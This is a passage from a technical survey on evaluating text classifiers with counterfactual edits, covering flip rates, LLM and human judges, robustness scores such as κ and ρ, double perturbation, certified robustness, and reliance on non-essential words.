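| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly for an edit | 88% | 0.70 | 277 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked first for the important words | 85% | 0.72 | 312 |

No generator was best on all three measures. HotFlip stayed closest to the original but produced the least predictable wording. Polyjuice did the reverse, and it seldom flipped the prediction. The results also depended on the task. On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, CLOSS flipped 99% of predictions and HotFlip 88%, but the two GPT-4 Turbo methods flipped only 42% and 26%.

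A high flip rate is not necessarily good for a tester. A generator that always reversed the meaning would flip nearly every prediction of an excellent classifier and find no errors.

Perplexity is also a poor substitute for human judgements of fluency. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) tested three generators on US Federal Reserve sentences that a classifier labelled as favouring tighter monetary policy, looser policy or neither. Native English speakers provided 1,500 fluency ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The generator with the lowest average perplexity (37) received the lowest rating (2.86), while the one with the highest perplexity (101) received the highest rating (3.43). Across all the texts, the correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was −0.06.

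Central bank employees then rated a small sample of five edited sentences per generator. They broadly agreed with the other readers about fluency but gave average plausibility ratings of only 1.83 to 2.45 out of 5. Many of their complaints were about irrelevant changes or misused technical terms. A SparCAssist user without specialist knowledge might therefore accept a sentence that a specialist would find implausible.

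Closeness is easier to measure than plausibility, but a distance alone does not show whether a smaller edit was possible. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a way to check this by feeding a generator its own output. Suppose that a generator turns text A into text B and the prediction flips. Changing B back into A would flip it again, so the smallest edit of B that flips the prediction cannot be larger than the edit from A to B. If the generator makes a larger edit when it receives B, it has missed a smaller one. The measure of this excess is

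max(0, d(E(E(x)), E(x)) − d(E(x), x)),

where E is the generator and d counts the words inserted, deleted or replaced.

On 500 IMDb reviews, the average excess after one such step was 6.21 words for Polyjuice, 0.86 for MiCE and 0.01 for TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. On newsgroup posts, MiCE's excess was 11.11 words. A positive value proves that the generator missed a smaller edit, but one may still exist when the value is zero. TextFooler had the lowest excess on IMDb but flipped only 62% of the predictions, compared with 100% for MiCE. The same check would work for SparCAssist if the tester kept the set of replaceable positions fixed.

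### Who decides whether the label has changed

People's judgements are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models for this step too. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found in *FitCF* that when Llama 3 8B listed the important words in AG News articles, 64.5% of its lists included words that were not in the article. FitCF therefore takes the words from a fine-tuned BERT classifier and has a language model edit them. It discards edits that do not change BERT's label and puts the rest, paired with their originals, into the prompt as examples for new edits. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the flip rate on AG News was 21.5% under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method and between 39% and 77% under FitCF, depending on how it chose the important words.

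In these measurements, however, the same model wrote and labelled each edit. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, had flip rates of 94% to 96% on AG News, well above those of the largest. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at recognizing the underlying context and therefore less likely to change its label. If so, the flip rate partly measures how easily a few words mislead the labelling model.

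A stricter approach is to make each edit pass several checks. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, study classifiers that identify a reviewer's opinion of each feature of a product. Changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth" adds a negative word but leaves praise for the same feature. Their system accepts an edit only if

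- the opinion of the chosen feature changes;
- opinions of other features stay the same;
- the overall meaning stays close to the original;
- the edit is small;
- the sentence is fluent;
- the sentence does not contradict itself.

An external evaluator still found contradictions in 4.6% of the accepted edits, compared with 46.7% for edits that swapped in words of opposite sentiment, 18.9% for a masked language model and 14.6% for prompting alone. Flip rate alone would have favored a worse version of the system. When Rafiuddin and colleagues removed the check on other features, the flip rate rose from 92.4% to 94.1%, but the share of edits that preserved opinions about those features fell from 91.1% to 69.6%.

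The checks have drawbacks for testing. They use classifiers to detect whether the opinions have changed, so the classifiers' mistakes enter the test set. The contradiction filter also removes mixed statements about a feature, although real reviewers make them and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's networks often misclassify mixed reviews.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They used two prompting methods to have five language models edit texts from AG News, SST-2 and SNLI so that the correct label would change. They then compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people on 45 edits per dataset from each editing model and method. At least two people labelled each edit. For one set of edits written by Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives the percentage whose label had changed according to each judge.

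| Judge | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on the dataset | 31.1 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the dataset | 37.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the writer of the edits | 62.2 | 85.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4 | 88.9 | 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 93.3 | 66.7 |
| People | 80.0 | 62.2 | 100.0 |

The models found fewer changed labels than people did on the news and inference tasks but more on film reviews, so no single correction would make their labels match people's. The choice of labels can greatly affect a test's result. Suppose a sentiment classifier labelled all 45 original reviews correctly and changed its prediction on every edited copy. About 38% of the new predictions would be wrong by the people's labels, but only about 7% by Phi-4's.

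A judge's accuracy on ordinary texts was a poor guide to its reliability on edited ones. BERT had an F1 score of 95.1 out of 100 on AG News and Phi-4 had 80.5, yet Phi-4's verdicts on the edited articles were much closer to people's. Across the study, the models that agreed best with people were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. A judge trained on the same data as the classifier under test may have learned the same shortcuts, and would then approve the errors the test should find. Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. The language models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

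The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With only 45 texts, a figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The annotators also judged that the label had changed in every SNLI edit, for all five writers and both methods, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords influenced these judgments.

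An edited news story can be hard for both people and models to label. Llama 3 70B changed a few words in a baseball report to try to turn it into business news, so that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters", but it kept the teams and the score. A model judging the story chose "business" after some hesitation, while a reader who knows the pitcher might choose "sports". Neither answer is clearly right, so a tester should discard the story instead of counting either prediction as an error. Testers can identify such cases by asking several people to label each flip, with "no correct label" as an option.

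## Local robustness and how it is scored

After people have judged a classifier's answers on edited texts, the tester has to turn their judgements into a number. Zhang and colleagues begin with a quantity they call local risk. Take a film review and all the texts that differ from it slightly, which together form its neighbourhood. The classifier's decision boundary divides these texts into positive and negative ones, and the boundary that experts would draw divides them by their reference labels. The classifier is wrong about every text that lies between the two boundaries. Local risk is the share of the neighbourhood that these texts take up:

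local risk = volume between the two boundaries / volume of the neighbourhood.

Local robustness is usually a stricter notion. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a classifier f locally robust at an input x with reference label y if

f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x.

A single wrong answer breaks this condition, even though one error among thousands of nearby texts would hardly change the local risk. The condition also assumes that every text within distance ε has the same reference label as x. This can fail for text, for example when replacing "love" with "hate" changes the label. Local risk does not need this assumption, because it allows the experts' boundary to run through the neighbourhood.

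Some researchers call a classifier robust if it gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, whether or not that answer is correct. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects this definition because a classifier that always outputs one label would satisfy it. Several of the scores below have the same weakness.

### Why SparCAssist does not sample the neighbourhood

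In principle, a tester could estimate local risk without knowing where either boundary is. The tester would draw texts from the neighbourhood at random, ask experts to label them, and count the classifier's errors. If the classifier mislabelled 12 of 200 texts, the estimate would be 6%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues give up this approach because language is discrete. A point drawn at random near a sentence's embeddings almost never corresponds to words, and it is unclear what "volume" would mean for a set of sentences. Numerical inputs do not have this problem. For a toy network with two numbers as input, Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a method that proves that the output is correct on at least 94.3% of a square region.

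With text, a tester can avoid the problem by counting sentences instead of measuring volume. The tester would fix a list of permitted edits, such as certain synonyms at each position, and draw from it at random. *Label Forensics* (2025) instead describes a program that converts a sentence to numbers, adds random noise, and decodes the result into a new sentence. The program then searches for the largest amount of noise at which the classifier still gives the original label to, say, 70% of the new sentences. This produces real text, but it measures only whether the label stays the same, even though the correct label for some of the new sentences may be different.

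Estimating local risk would therefore still require people to label the sample, and they would spend most of their time on texts that the classifier classifies correctly. If the local risk were 2%, they would label about 50 texts for each error they found. SparCAssist saves this effort by showing people only edits that flip the prediction.

### The risk score

Users rate how much they agree with the new prediction, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Zhang and colleagues chose a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question because the correct boundary is vague and subjective. If f is the rating, each user's risk score is the average of 5 − f over the counterfactual instances in that user's session.

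| User | Ratings | 5 − f | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 3 | 8/4 = 2.0 |
| Second | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 8/2 = 4.0 |

The final score is an average of the users' scores, weighted by the number of instances each user handled:

(4 × 2.0 + 2 × 4.0) / 6 = 2.67.

The scale runs from 0, when everyone fully agrees with every new prediction, to 4, when everyone fully disagrees. Because of the weights, the result is the average of 5 − f over all six ratings, whereas an unweighted average of the two users' scores would have been 3.0. The weights also give a user who rates 40 instances twice the combined influence of four users who rate five each.

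The average also doesn't show how the ratings are distributed. Four ratings of 3 give a score of 2.0, and so do two ratings of 5 and two of 1. In the first case the users are unsure about every prediction, while in the second they have found two clear errors. A developer would respond differently to these results, so the tester should report the ratings along with the score.

### Two classifiers with the same score

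The score has a more serious flaw. For a randomly chosen edited text, local risk can be written as

P(flip) × P(wrong | flip) + P(no flip) × P(wrong | no flip),

where P(wrong | flip) is the probability that the prediction is wrong, given that it has flipped. The SparCAssist score reflects only P(wrong | flip). It contains no information about how often the classifier flips or how often it should have flipped but did not.

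A hypothetical test compares classifiers on 1,000 edited copies of a positive review. All the classifiers label the original review correctly. In 100 of the copies, the edit changes the reference label to negative. Users see every case where a classifier's prediction for a copy differs from its prediction for the original, and give a 5 if the new prediction is right and a 1 if it is wrong.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Always "positive" |
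|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| Correct flips | 6 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong flips | 4 | 60 | 0 |
| Missed changes | 94 | 10 | 100 |
| Risk score | 1.6 | 1.6 | Undefined |
| Local risk | 9.8% | 7.0% | 10.0% |

Classifiers A and B have the same score because 40% of each one's flips are wrong, but the score doesn't reflect two differences between them. B makes 15 times as many wrong flips as A, so A is much better for an application in which harmless rewording must not change the answer. However, A misses 94 of the 100 real changes of opinion, so it makes more errors in total than B.

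A classifier that always predicts "positive" never flips its label, so users have no flips to rate and the formula divides by zero. A tester who treated the absence of flips as a good result would approve a useless classifier.

SparCAssist's search passes over the missed changes it produces. If the tool replaces "love" with "hate" and the prediction stays positive, the classifier has made an error, but the tool treats the replacement as an incomplete attempt at a flip and goes on to replace another word. Contrast consistency counts a missed change as a failure.

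The score also depends on how the tool chooses words. The template method tends to reverse the meaning, so users will agree with most of its flips, which lowers the score. HotFlip may find more wrong flips in the same classifier and give it a higher score. Developers should therefore use the same method, source texts and limit on replacements when they compare two classifiers.

The tester can easily fix most of these problems by reporting how many texts the tool tried, how many it flipped, and how many of the flips people judged wrong. Suppose the tool flips 5 of 100 reviews for one classifier and 80 of 100 for another, and people reject 40% of the flips in both cases. The risk scores would be equal, but the tester would have found wrong flips for 2% of the first classifier's reviews and 32% of the second's. The tester can also look for missed changes by giving users a random sample of the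 copies that did not flip.

### κ and ρ: counting every one-word flip

Developers increasingly use text classifiers to check chatbot output. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, gives the example of a bank that does not want its chatbot to offer financial advice. A classifier checks each reply before the customer sees it, so the bank needs to know how reliable the classifier is.

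Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025), in *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, measure how often a classifier flips when one word changes. They take sentences that the classifier labels correctly and every word in its vocabulary. For each pair of a sentence and a word, they ask whether putting the word in place of any one word of the sentence would flip the prediction. They define two measures from the answers:

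- κ(w), the flip capability of a word w, is the share of sentences that w can flip.
- ρ, the classifier's robustness to one-word changes, is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which no position produces a flip.

The two are related by ρ = 1 − (average κ over the vocabulary). Here is a made-up example with two sentences and a vocabulary of three words.

| Sentence | "is" | "story" | "terrible" |
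|---|---|---|---|
| "the movie was awesome" | Flip | No flip | Flip |
| "what a great film" | No flip | No flip | Flip |
| κ | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Three of the six pairs have no flip, so ρ is 50%. The flip caused by "is" is an error, but "terrible" should flip both predictions, since "the movie was terrible" and "what a terrible film" are negative. On this table, a classifier that made no errors would have a ρ of 67%, and one that always answered "positive" would have 100%. So a higher ρ is not always better, and nobody knows what value a perfect classifier would have on a real dataset.

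The vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so checking every pair is slow. For BERT, it took Xu and colleagues 197 hours on one graphics processor for a dataset of news articles and 115 hours for one of film reviews. They also developed a faster estimate. Their program hides one word at a time and uses the gradient at the gap to predict which replacement words would most lower the probability of the correct label. It tries the most promising words first and stops after 512 failures in a row, then does the same with words that have already flipped many similar sentences. This can miss flips, so the estimated ρ is an upper bound. The estimates were 91.5% for news and 86.4% for reviews, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%.

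They applied the estimate to BERT classifiers for four tasks, before and after retraining them on altered sentences. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test sentences, ρ on 1,000 training sentences, and ρ on the test set, all as percentages.

| Task | Version | Accuracy | ρ, training | ρ, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Original | 93.7 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| | Retrained | 94.3 | 97.4 | 94.1 |
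| Film reviews | Original | 87.7 | 86.4 | 77.2 |
| | Retrained | 87.5 | 99.8 | 83.1 |
| SST-2 | Original | 80.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| | Retrained | 79.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
| Hate speech | Original | 94.5 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| | Retrained | 93.7 | 96.6 | 92.5 |

The news and hate speech classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, but one-word changes flipped the hate speech classifier about three times as often. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because adding one abusive word can turn a harmless sentence into hate speech, while one word rarely turns a sports report into business news. Comparing classifiers on the same task is more informative. Retraining raised the hate speech classifier's ρ from 72.6% to 96.6% and lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point, so validation accuracy would not have distinguished the two versions.

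The gains were smaller on test sentences. For film reviews, ρ rose to 99.8% on the training sentences but only to 83.1% on the test sentences. The test figure better indicates how a retrained classifier will behave on new text.

Even when ρ is high, many word changes can still flip a sentence's classification. Xu and colleagues considered about 20,000 words for the estimate, so a ρ of 92.5% means that an average test sentence still has around 1,500 words that can flip it. They also searched for one-word flips that kept the sentence close to its original meaning, according to an automatic measure. For the hate speech classifier, they found at least one such flip for 92.1% of correctly labelled test sentences before retraining and 64.4% afterwards. ρ is closer to the chance that an arbitrary word change flips the classification, while the search shows how many sentences have at least one flip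 thatroughly preserves meaning.

### Flips that are not errors

κ and ρ count a flip whatever the edit does to the meaning. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Xu and colleagues examined the words with the highest κ. On news, "Linux" could flip 49% of sentences. A single mention of Linux seldom turns a sports report into technology news, so most of these flips are probably errors. On film reviews, the words with the highest κ were mostly negatives such as "never", which often do reverse an opinion. The same value of κ can therefore indicate a shortcut in one task and correct behaviour in another.

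This also makes the retraining results harder to interpret. One method Xu and colleagues used inserts words that are common under other labels but keeps the sentence's original label. If "terrible" replaces "awesome" in a positive review, the retrained classifier learns from a wrong label. Some of the rise in ρ could then come from the classifier responding less to words that should matter. The nearly unchanged accuracy does not rule this out, but the developer could check by running the original and retrained classifiers on a contrast set.

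Xu and colleagues asked people whether the edited sentences in a sample of flips still had their original label. The sample had 100 sentences from each of two datasets, and two online workers judged each one. They said yes in 87% of judgements on news and 93% on film reviews. For two older methods that can change several words, the figures were 80% and 82% on news and 69% and 83% on reviews. Most of the one-word flips in the sample were therefore real errors. However, the program had selected these edits for fluency and closeness to the original, so the figures do not apply to all the flips behind κ and ρ, many of which come from nonsensical sentences.

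A tester could combine the strengths of the two approaches. Xu and colleagues count flips without judging them, and SparCAssist's users judge flips without anyone counting how common they are. The tester could instead draw flips at random from the table of sentences and words and have people judge those. If 16% of pairs flipped and people judged a quarter of the sampled flips to be errors, about 4% of pairs would contain a wrong flip. (The flips have to come from a random draw, since a search for the most effective ones would bias the result.)

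In the paper, the most powerful 0.1% of words can flip as much as 49.4% of film reviews. Chandler's press account, which is easy to misread, says that a tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The 49.4% is a share of reviews, not of all flips, since other words can flip the same reviews. The average κ on film reviews was 16.2%, so even if those few words flipped every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of the word-review pairs that flip.

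### Fragile sentences near the test set

A classifier can keep the same prediction under every tested edit to a review, yet change its prediction when one of those edits is made to a very similar review. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) looks for such cases. The paper calls a classifier first-order robust on a test sentence if replacing words with synonyms does not flip its prediction, and second-order robust if this also holds for natural sentences close to the test sentence.

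Their method changes a sentence in two stages. First, a masked language model replaces a few words of the test sentence to produce a neighbouring sentence, which may have a different meaning. The method then replaces one word of the neighbour with a synonym, such as "film" with "movie", and compares the classifier's predictions before and after the replacement. If they differ, the neighbour is a vulnerable example. Nobody has to know the neighbour's reference label, because a true synonym should not change it.

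In one test sentence, a film resembles a bad high school production of *Grease*, without the benefit of song. A classifier trained to withstand synonyms gave the same label when "unhealthy" replaced "bad". After the program changed "grease" to "musicals", the classifier labelled the version with "bad" negative (60% probability) and the version with "unhealthy" positive (67% probability).

The researchers tested classifiers on 872 sentences from SST-2. Four of the classifiers had undergone training meant to guarantee robustness to the same synonyms. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which each search succeeded. The first column is for an ordinary attack, which looks for synonym replacements that make the classifier mislabel the test sentence itself. It covers only 100 sentences because the attack is slow.

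| Robustly trained classifier | Ordinary attack | Vulnerable neighbour, up to 2 words changed | Vulnerable neighbour, up to 6 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 28.0 | 81.5 | 88.4 |
| Convolutional | 23.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 |
| LSTM | 24.0 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Transformer | 56.0 | 91.2 | 96.2 |

Although the last search allowed six changes, the vulnerable neighbours found for the convolutional network and the transformer differed from the test sentences by only 1.3 words on average. Good results on the test sentences are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle very similar sentences.

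These percentages do not measure how common vulnerable sentences are. A 96% success rate is compatible with a low local risk, because a search through many neighbours may well find one that fails even if nearly all the others are fine. In another experiment, 34 test sentences had more than 2.3 million neighbours within three changes.

Some of the synonyms were also doubtful. For example, calling a school production "unhealthy" is not quite the same as calling it bad. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had people judge 100 successful cases, the perceived sentiment stayed the same after the replacement in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the vulnerable neighbours. In up to 29% of the reported failures, therefore, the meaning may have changed or readers may have disagreed about it.

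A vulnerable example shows that a classifier is inconsistent at one point. The search with up to two changes tries every neighbour the language model proposes, so if it finds no vulnerable example, none exists among those neighbours for the chosen pair of synonyms. The search with up to six changes follows only the 20 most promising sentences at each step, so it can miss vulnerable examples.

The same study also averages over a neighbourhood, an approach close to the sampling that SparCAssist gave up. It measured gender bias as the change in the predicted probability of a positive label when "actress" replaced "actor". The average change was slightly negative on the two sentences in the filtered test set that contained the word, but became positive when the study extended the test to about 142,000 neighbouring sentences. Testers can therefore sample a neighbourhood of text if a language model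 proposes the sentences. This test needed no human labels only because the two versions should have received the same prediction. Edits that may change the reference label still need human labels.

### Proving that no flip exists

A search for failures can prove that there are none only if it covers every possibility. The exact calculation of ρ does this for one-word changes. If it finds no flips for a sentence, no single replacement from the vocabulary can change that sentence's label. With several replacements, there are too many combinations to check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical IMDb review has about 10^31 variants even if each word has at most eight permitted substitutes.

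Certification proves that a classifier labels every variant in such a set correctly, without running it on each one. Jia and colleagues define a word's substitutes as its nearest neighbours among embeddings designed to keep opposites apart, and they use a language model to exclude those that make the sentence much less likely. They then apply interval bound propagation, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also used. For each position in the review, this method finds the smallest and largest value of each embedding number across the permitted words. It passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain a range for the final score. If even the worst score in that range gives the correct label, no combination of substitutes can cause an error.

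Suppose "is" and "seems" are the permitted substitutes for "was", and a simple classifier computes its score as 1.2 − 2a − b, where a and b are the two numbers in the word's embedding. The classifier predicts "positive" when the score is above zero.

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| is | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| seems | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Worst values in the ranges | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

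All three words give a positive score, but the lowest score within the ranges is negative because it combines the first number of "is" with the second number of "seems". No word has that embedding, but the method has to allow for it, so it cannot certify the sentence. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 1.2, the lowest score would be 0.1 and the certificate would succeed. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's terms, the method is sound but incomplete, because a certificate proves that there is no flip, but the method can fail to certify a sentence that has none. Complete methods always reach an answer, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

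To get useful certificates, Jia and colleagues had to train networks to keep the ranges narrow. They also attacked each network with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines edited reviews to find an error. The true percentage of reviews on which a network is correct for every variant must lie between the certified percentage and the percentage that survive the attack. These are the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDb reviews:

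| Training | Certified | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random variants added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To keep the ranges narrow | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the last network, the two methods agree to within a percentage point. For the network trained on random variants, the true figure could be from 0.3% to 35.2%. Certifying all 1,000 reviews for the last network took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. The robust training reduced accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%, so a developer who wants the guarantee would have to accept many more ordinary errors.

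The guarantee covers only permitted substitutes in the reviews that the program certified, not added or deleted words, paraphrases or new reviews. The vulnerable neighbours in *Double Perturbation* illustrate this limit, since three of its four robustly trained classifiers used Jia and colleagues' training method. The guarantee is also harmful if the list treats words like "good" and "bad" as interchangeable. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbouring words, and those words to their own neighbours, more than 19,000 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group that contained both "excellent" and "terrible". Their certificates avoid such chains by allowing only direct substitutes for the original word.

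### Certificates for larger models

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the technique to changed characters as well as synonyms. The technique works less well for deep networks because the ranges tend to widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to certify BERT.

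Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the model as a black box. In its simplest form for text, a program repeatedly hides most of the words at random, runs the classifier on what remains, and takes a majority vote. Suppose it keeps 2 of the 20 words in a sentence each time. If someone replaces one of the 20 words, there is only a 10% chance that a random selection includes it. Otherwise the classifier receives exactly the same input as before. The replacement can therefore change the vote by at most 10 percentage points. In general, if a text has n words, the program keeps s of them and someone replaces d, the largest possible change is

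Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. If at least 65% of the votes are for "positive", one replacement leaves at least 55% and cannot flip the result. Two replacements could change the vote by 19.5 points and leave only 45.5%, so the certificate covers one word and no more.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to large language models. It fills the gaps with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning differs from the main group's. Using ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,000 altered copies of each text, it certified predictions against an average of 1.58 replaced words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News. Leaving the gaps blank gave averages of 1.24 and 2.78.

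These certificates are weaker than Jia and colleagues' in three ways. They hold with 95% confidence, because the program estimates the vote from a sample. They apply to the majority vote, so a developer who deploys the underlying model without the voting step gets no guarantee. They guarantee only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong.

The use of synonyms raises another doubt, because the proof assumes that two versions of a text become identical once the program removes the words that differ. This is true if the program leaves the gaps blank or fills them using only the remaining words. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so two versions with different words in the same position could receive different synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues do not show that their synonym lists meet the assumption, and until someone does, the results for plain masking are safer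 to rely on.

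## Reliance on non-essential words

A word in a text is non-essential if replacing it does not change the reference label. Whether a word qualifies depends on how people read the text and which replacements they consider. "Was" is non-essential in "the movie was awesome" if the alternatives are "is" and "seemed", but "wasn't" would reverse the label.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express this as a probability. A word's probability of necessity is

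P(the label changes when another word takes its place | the word is present and the label is y),

where the other word is a random one that fits the context. If nine of ten fitting replacements for "was" keep the review positive and the tenth is "wasn't", the probability is 0.1. A director's name usually has a low probability of necessity, and "not" usually has a high one. The context can reverse this. The title "Titanic" rarely matters to the label of a film review, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" it carries the whole opinion.

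### Correlation, use and irrelevance

To say that a classifier has learned to rely on a non-essential word is to make several claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The word correlates with a label in the data | Counts of the word under each label |
| The classifier uses the word | Its predictions on texts with and without the word |
| The word is irrelevant to the task | People's labels for texts with and without the word |

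Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that correlation and irrelevance are independent. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" will correlate with positive reviews, although replacing it with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the label unchanged. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a collection consists of these four sentences in equal numbers:

| Sentence | Label |
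|---|---|
| "The pizza is delicious" | Positive |
| "The pizza isn't disappointing" | Positive |
| "The pizza is disappointing" | Negative |
| "The pizza isn't delicious" | Negative |

Every word occurs equally often under both labels, so no word correlates with either label. Yet swapping "is" and "isn't", or "delicious" and "disappointing", always reverses the label. Counting words therefore cannot reveal which ones are irrelevant. Eisenstein concludes that identifying them requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that an actor's name should not decide whether a review is favourable.

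### From a flip to reliance

Zhang and colleagues infer reliance on "was" from a single flip. Written out in full, the inference has six steps:

1. The classifier labels "the movie was awesome" positive and "the movie is awesome" negative.
2. Both sentences have the same reference label.
3. They differ only in one word, so replacing "was" with "is" caused the flip.
4. The replacement had this effect because it removed "was".
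5. The classifier therefore relied on "was" when it labelled the original sentence.
6. It relies on "was" in other reviews too.

A tester can check the first two steps by running the classifier and asking readers. The third holds for any classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, but it doesn't show which property of the sentence mattered. Replacing "was" with "is" changes a word, the tense, and the word pairs "movie was" and "was awesome". If the classifier relies on tense, "the movie looks awesome" should also score lower than "the movie looked awesome". If it relies only on the word "is", those two sentences should score about the same.

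The fourth step can fail because the new word may have caused the flip. These made-up probabilities of a positive label show the difference:

| Sentence | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "the movie was awesome" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "the movie is awesome" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "the movie seemed awesome" | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| "the movie looked awesome" | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Classifier A's confidence drops whenever "was" is removed or replaced, which is consistent with reliance on "was". Classifier B associates "is" with negative reviews and apparently made little use of "was". Both are faulty, but a developer would look for different causes in the training data. SparCAssist would show the same flip for both. Its HotFlip method also makes B's kind of flip more likely, because it searches the whole vocabulary for the token with the largest estimated effect. A developer can tell the two apart with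 little effort by trying several ordinary replacements for the same word.

If changing a non-essential word flips a classifier's prediction, that shows the word's effect in only one sentence. Whether the prediction flips also depends on how close the sentence was to the decision boundary. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the prediction and a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 does not, although the second shows much heavier reliance on the word. The average change in probability over many sentences is a better measure of that reliance than one flip.

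*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) presents a debugging tool that distinguishes a classifier's reliance on a word in one sentence from its reliance on that word in general. The tool shows users how important each word was to a prediction, and they can tell the classifier to ignore a word either in one example or in every example that contains it. In the paper's illustration, a classifier labels "There is a big difference between muslims and terrorists" as hate speech. A user could not tell from this sentence alone whether "muslims" or "terrorists" was responsible, so the tool also ranks words by their average importance across the training data and shows the examples behind each average.

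Failing to flip a classifier's prediction is weak evidence that the classifier does not rely on irrelevant words. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a negative Amazon review that a BERT classifier labelled correctly. The words that contributed most to the prediction included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Neither an automatic attack nor replacing ten of the contributing words with synonyms flipped the prediction. But deleting some of the irrelevant words made it positive, and inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review made that review's prediction negative. SparCAssist only replaces words, so it could miss such a fault.

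### What SparCAssist misses when it edits only the rationale

By default, SparCAssist replaces only the words that ExPred marks as the rationale, and ExPred was trained partly on human-marked rationales. The tool therefore tests for reliance on non-essential words mainly among the words most likely to be essential. Zhang and colleagues impose this limit because annotators would otherwise face an overwhelming number of edited copies. The limit saves work but conflicts with the tool's purpose in their opening example.

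The default setting can still find some of these faults. ExPred marks "movie" in "I love this movie", so the tool can replace it with "film". But ExPred's choices do not depend on the classifier under test. If it marks only "awesome" in "the movie was awesome", the tool never replaces "was" with "is", however strongly the classifier reacts to the verb. As the tool's formula is written, it also removes unmarked words before running the classifier, so "was" cannot affect either prediction, and a clean result provides no evidence about the verb.

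Users can mark other words as replaceable, so they can test "was", but they must first suspect it, and few people would suspect a verb's tense. A list of the words that matter most to the tested classifier, like the one in Lee and colleagues' tool, would give them better candidates. A tester could also mark the words that ExPred does not select. If ExPred selects 3 words in a 20-word sentence, the tester would mark the other 17 as replaceable, give the classifier the full sentence, and let HotFlip search for replacements that flip the prediction. Most flips that leave the sentence readable would be faults, except where ExPred had overlooked an essential word such as "not".

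Training a classifier to ignore words that people consider irrelevant can raise or lower its accuracy on new datasets. Lee and colleagues retrained classifiers this way, using existing annotations to simulate users' choices. The accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on SST rose from 82.0% to 94.5% on another collection of film reviews. For hate speech, they trained the classifier to ignore the names of social groups. Its accuracy on three datasets it had not been trained on changed by between −5.2 and +3.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the training settings.

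### UNMASK: testing a pattern across many texts

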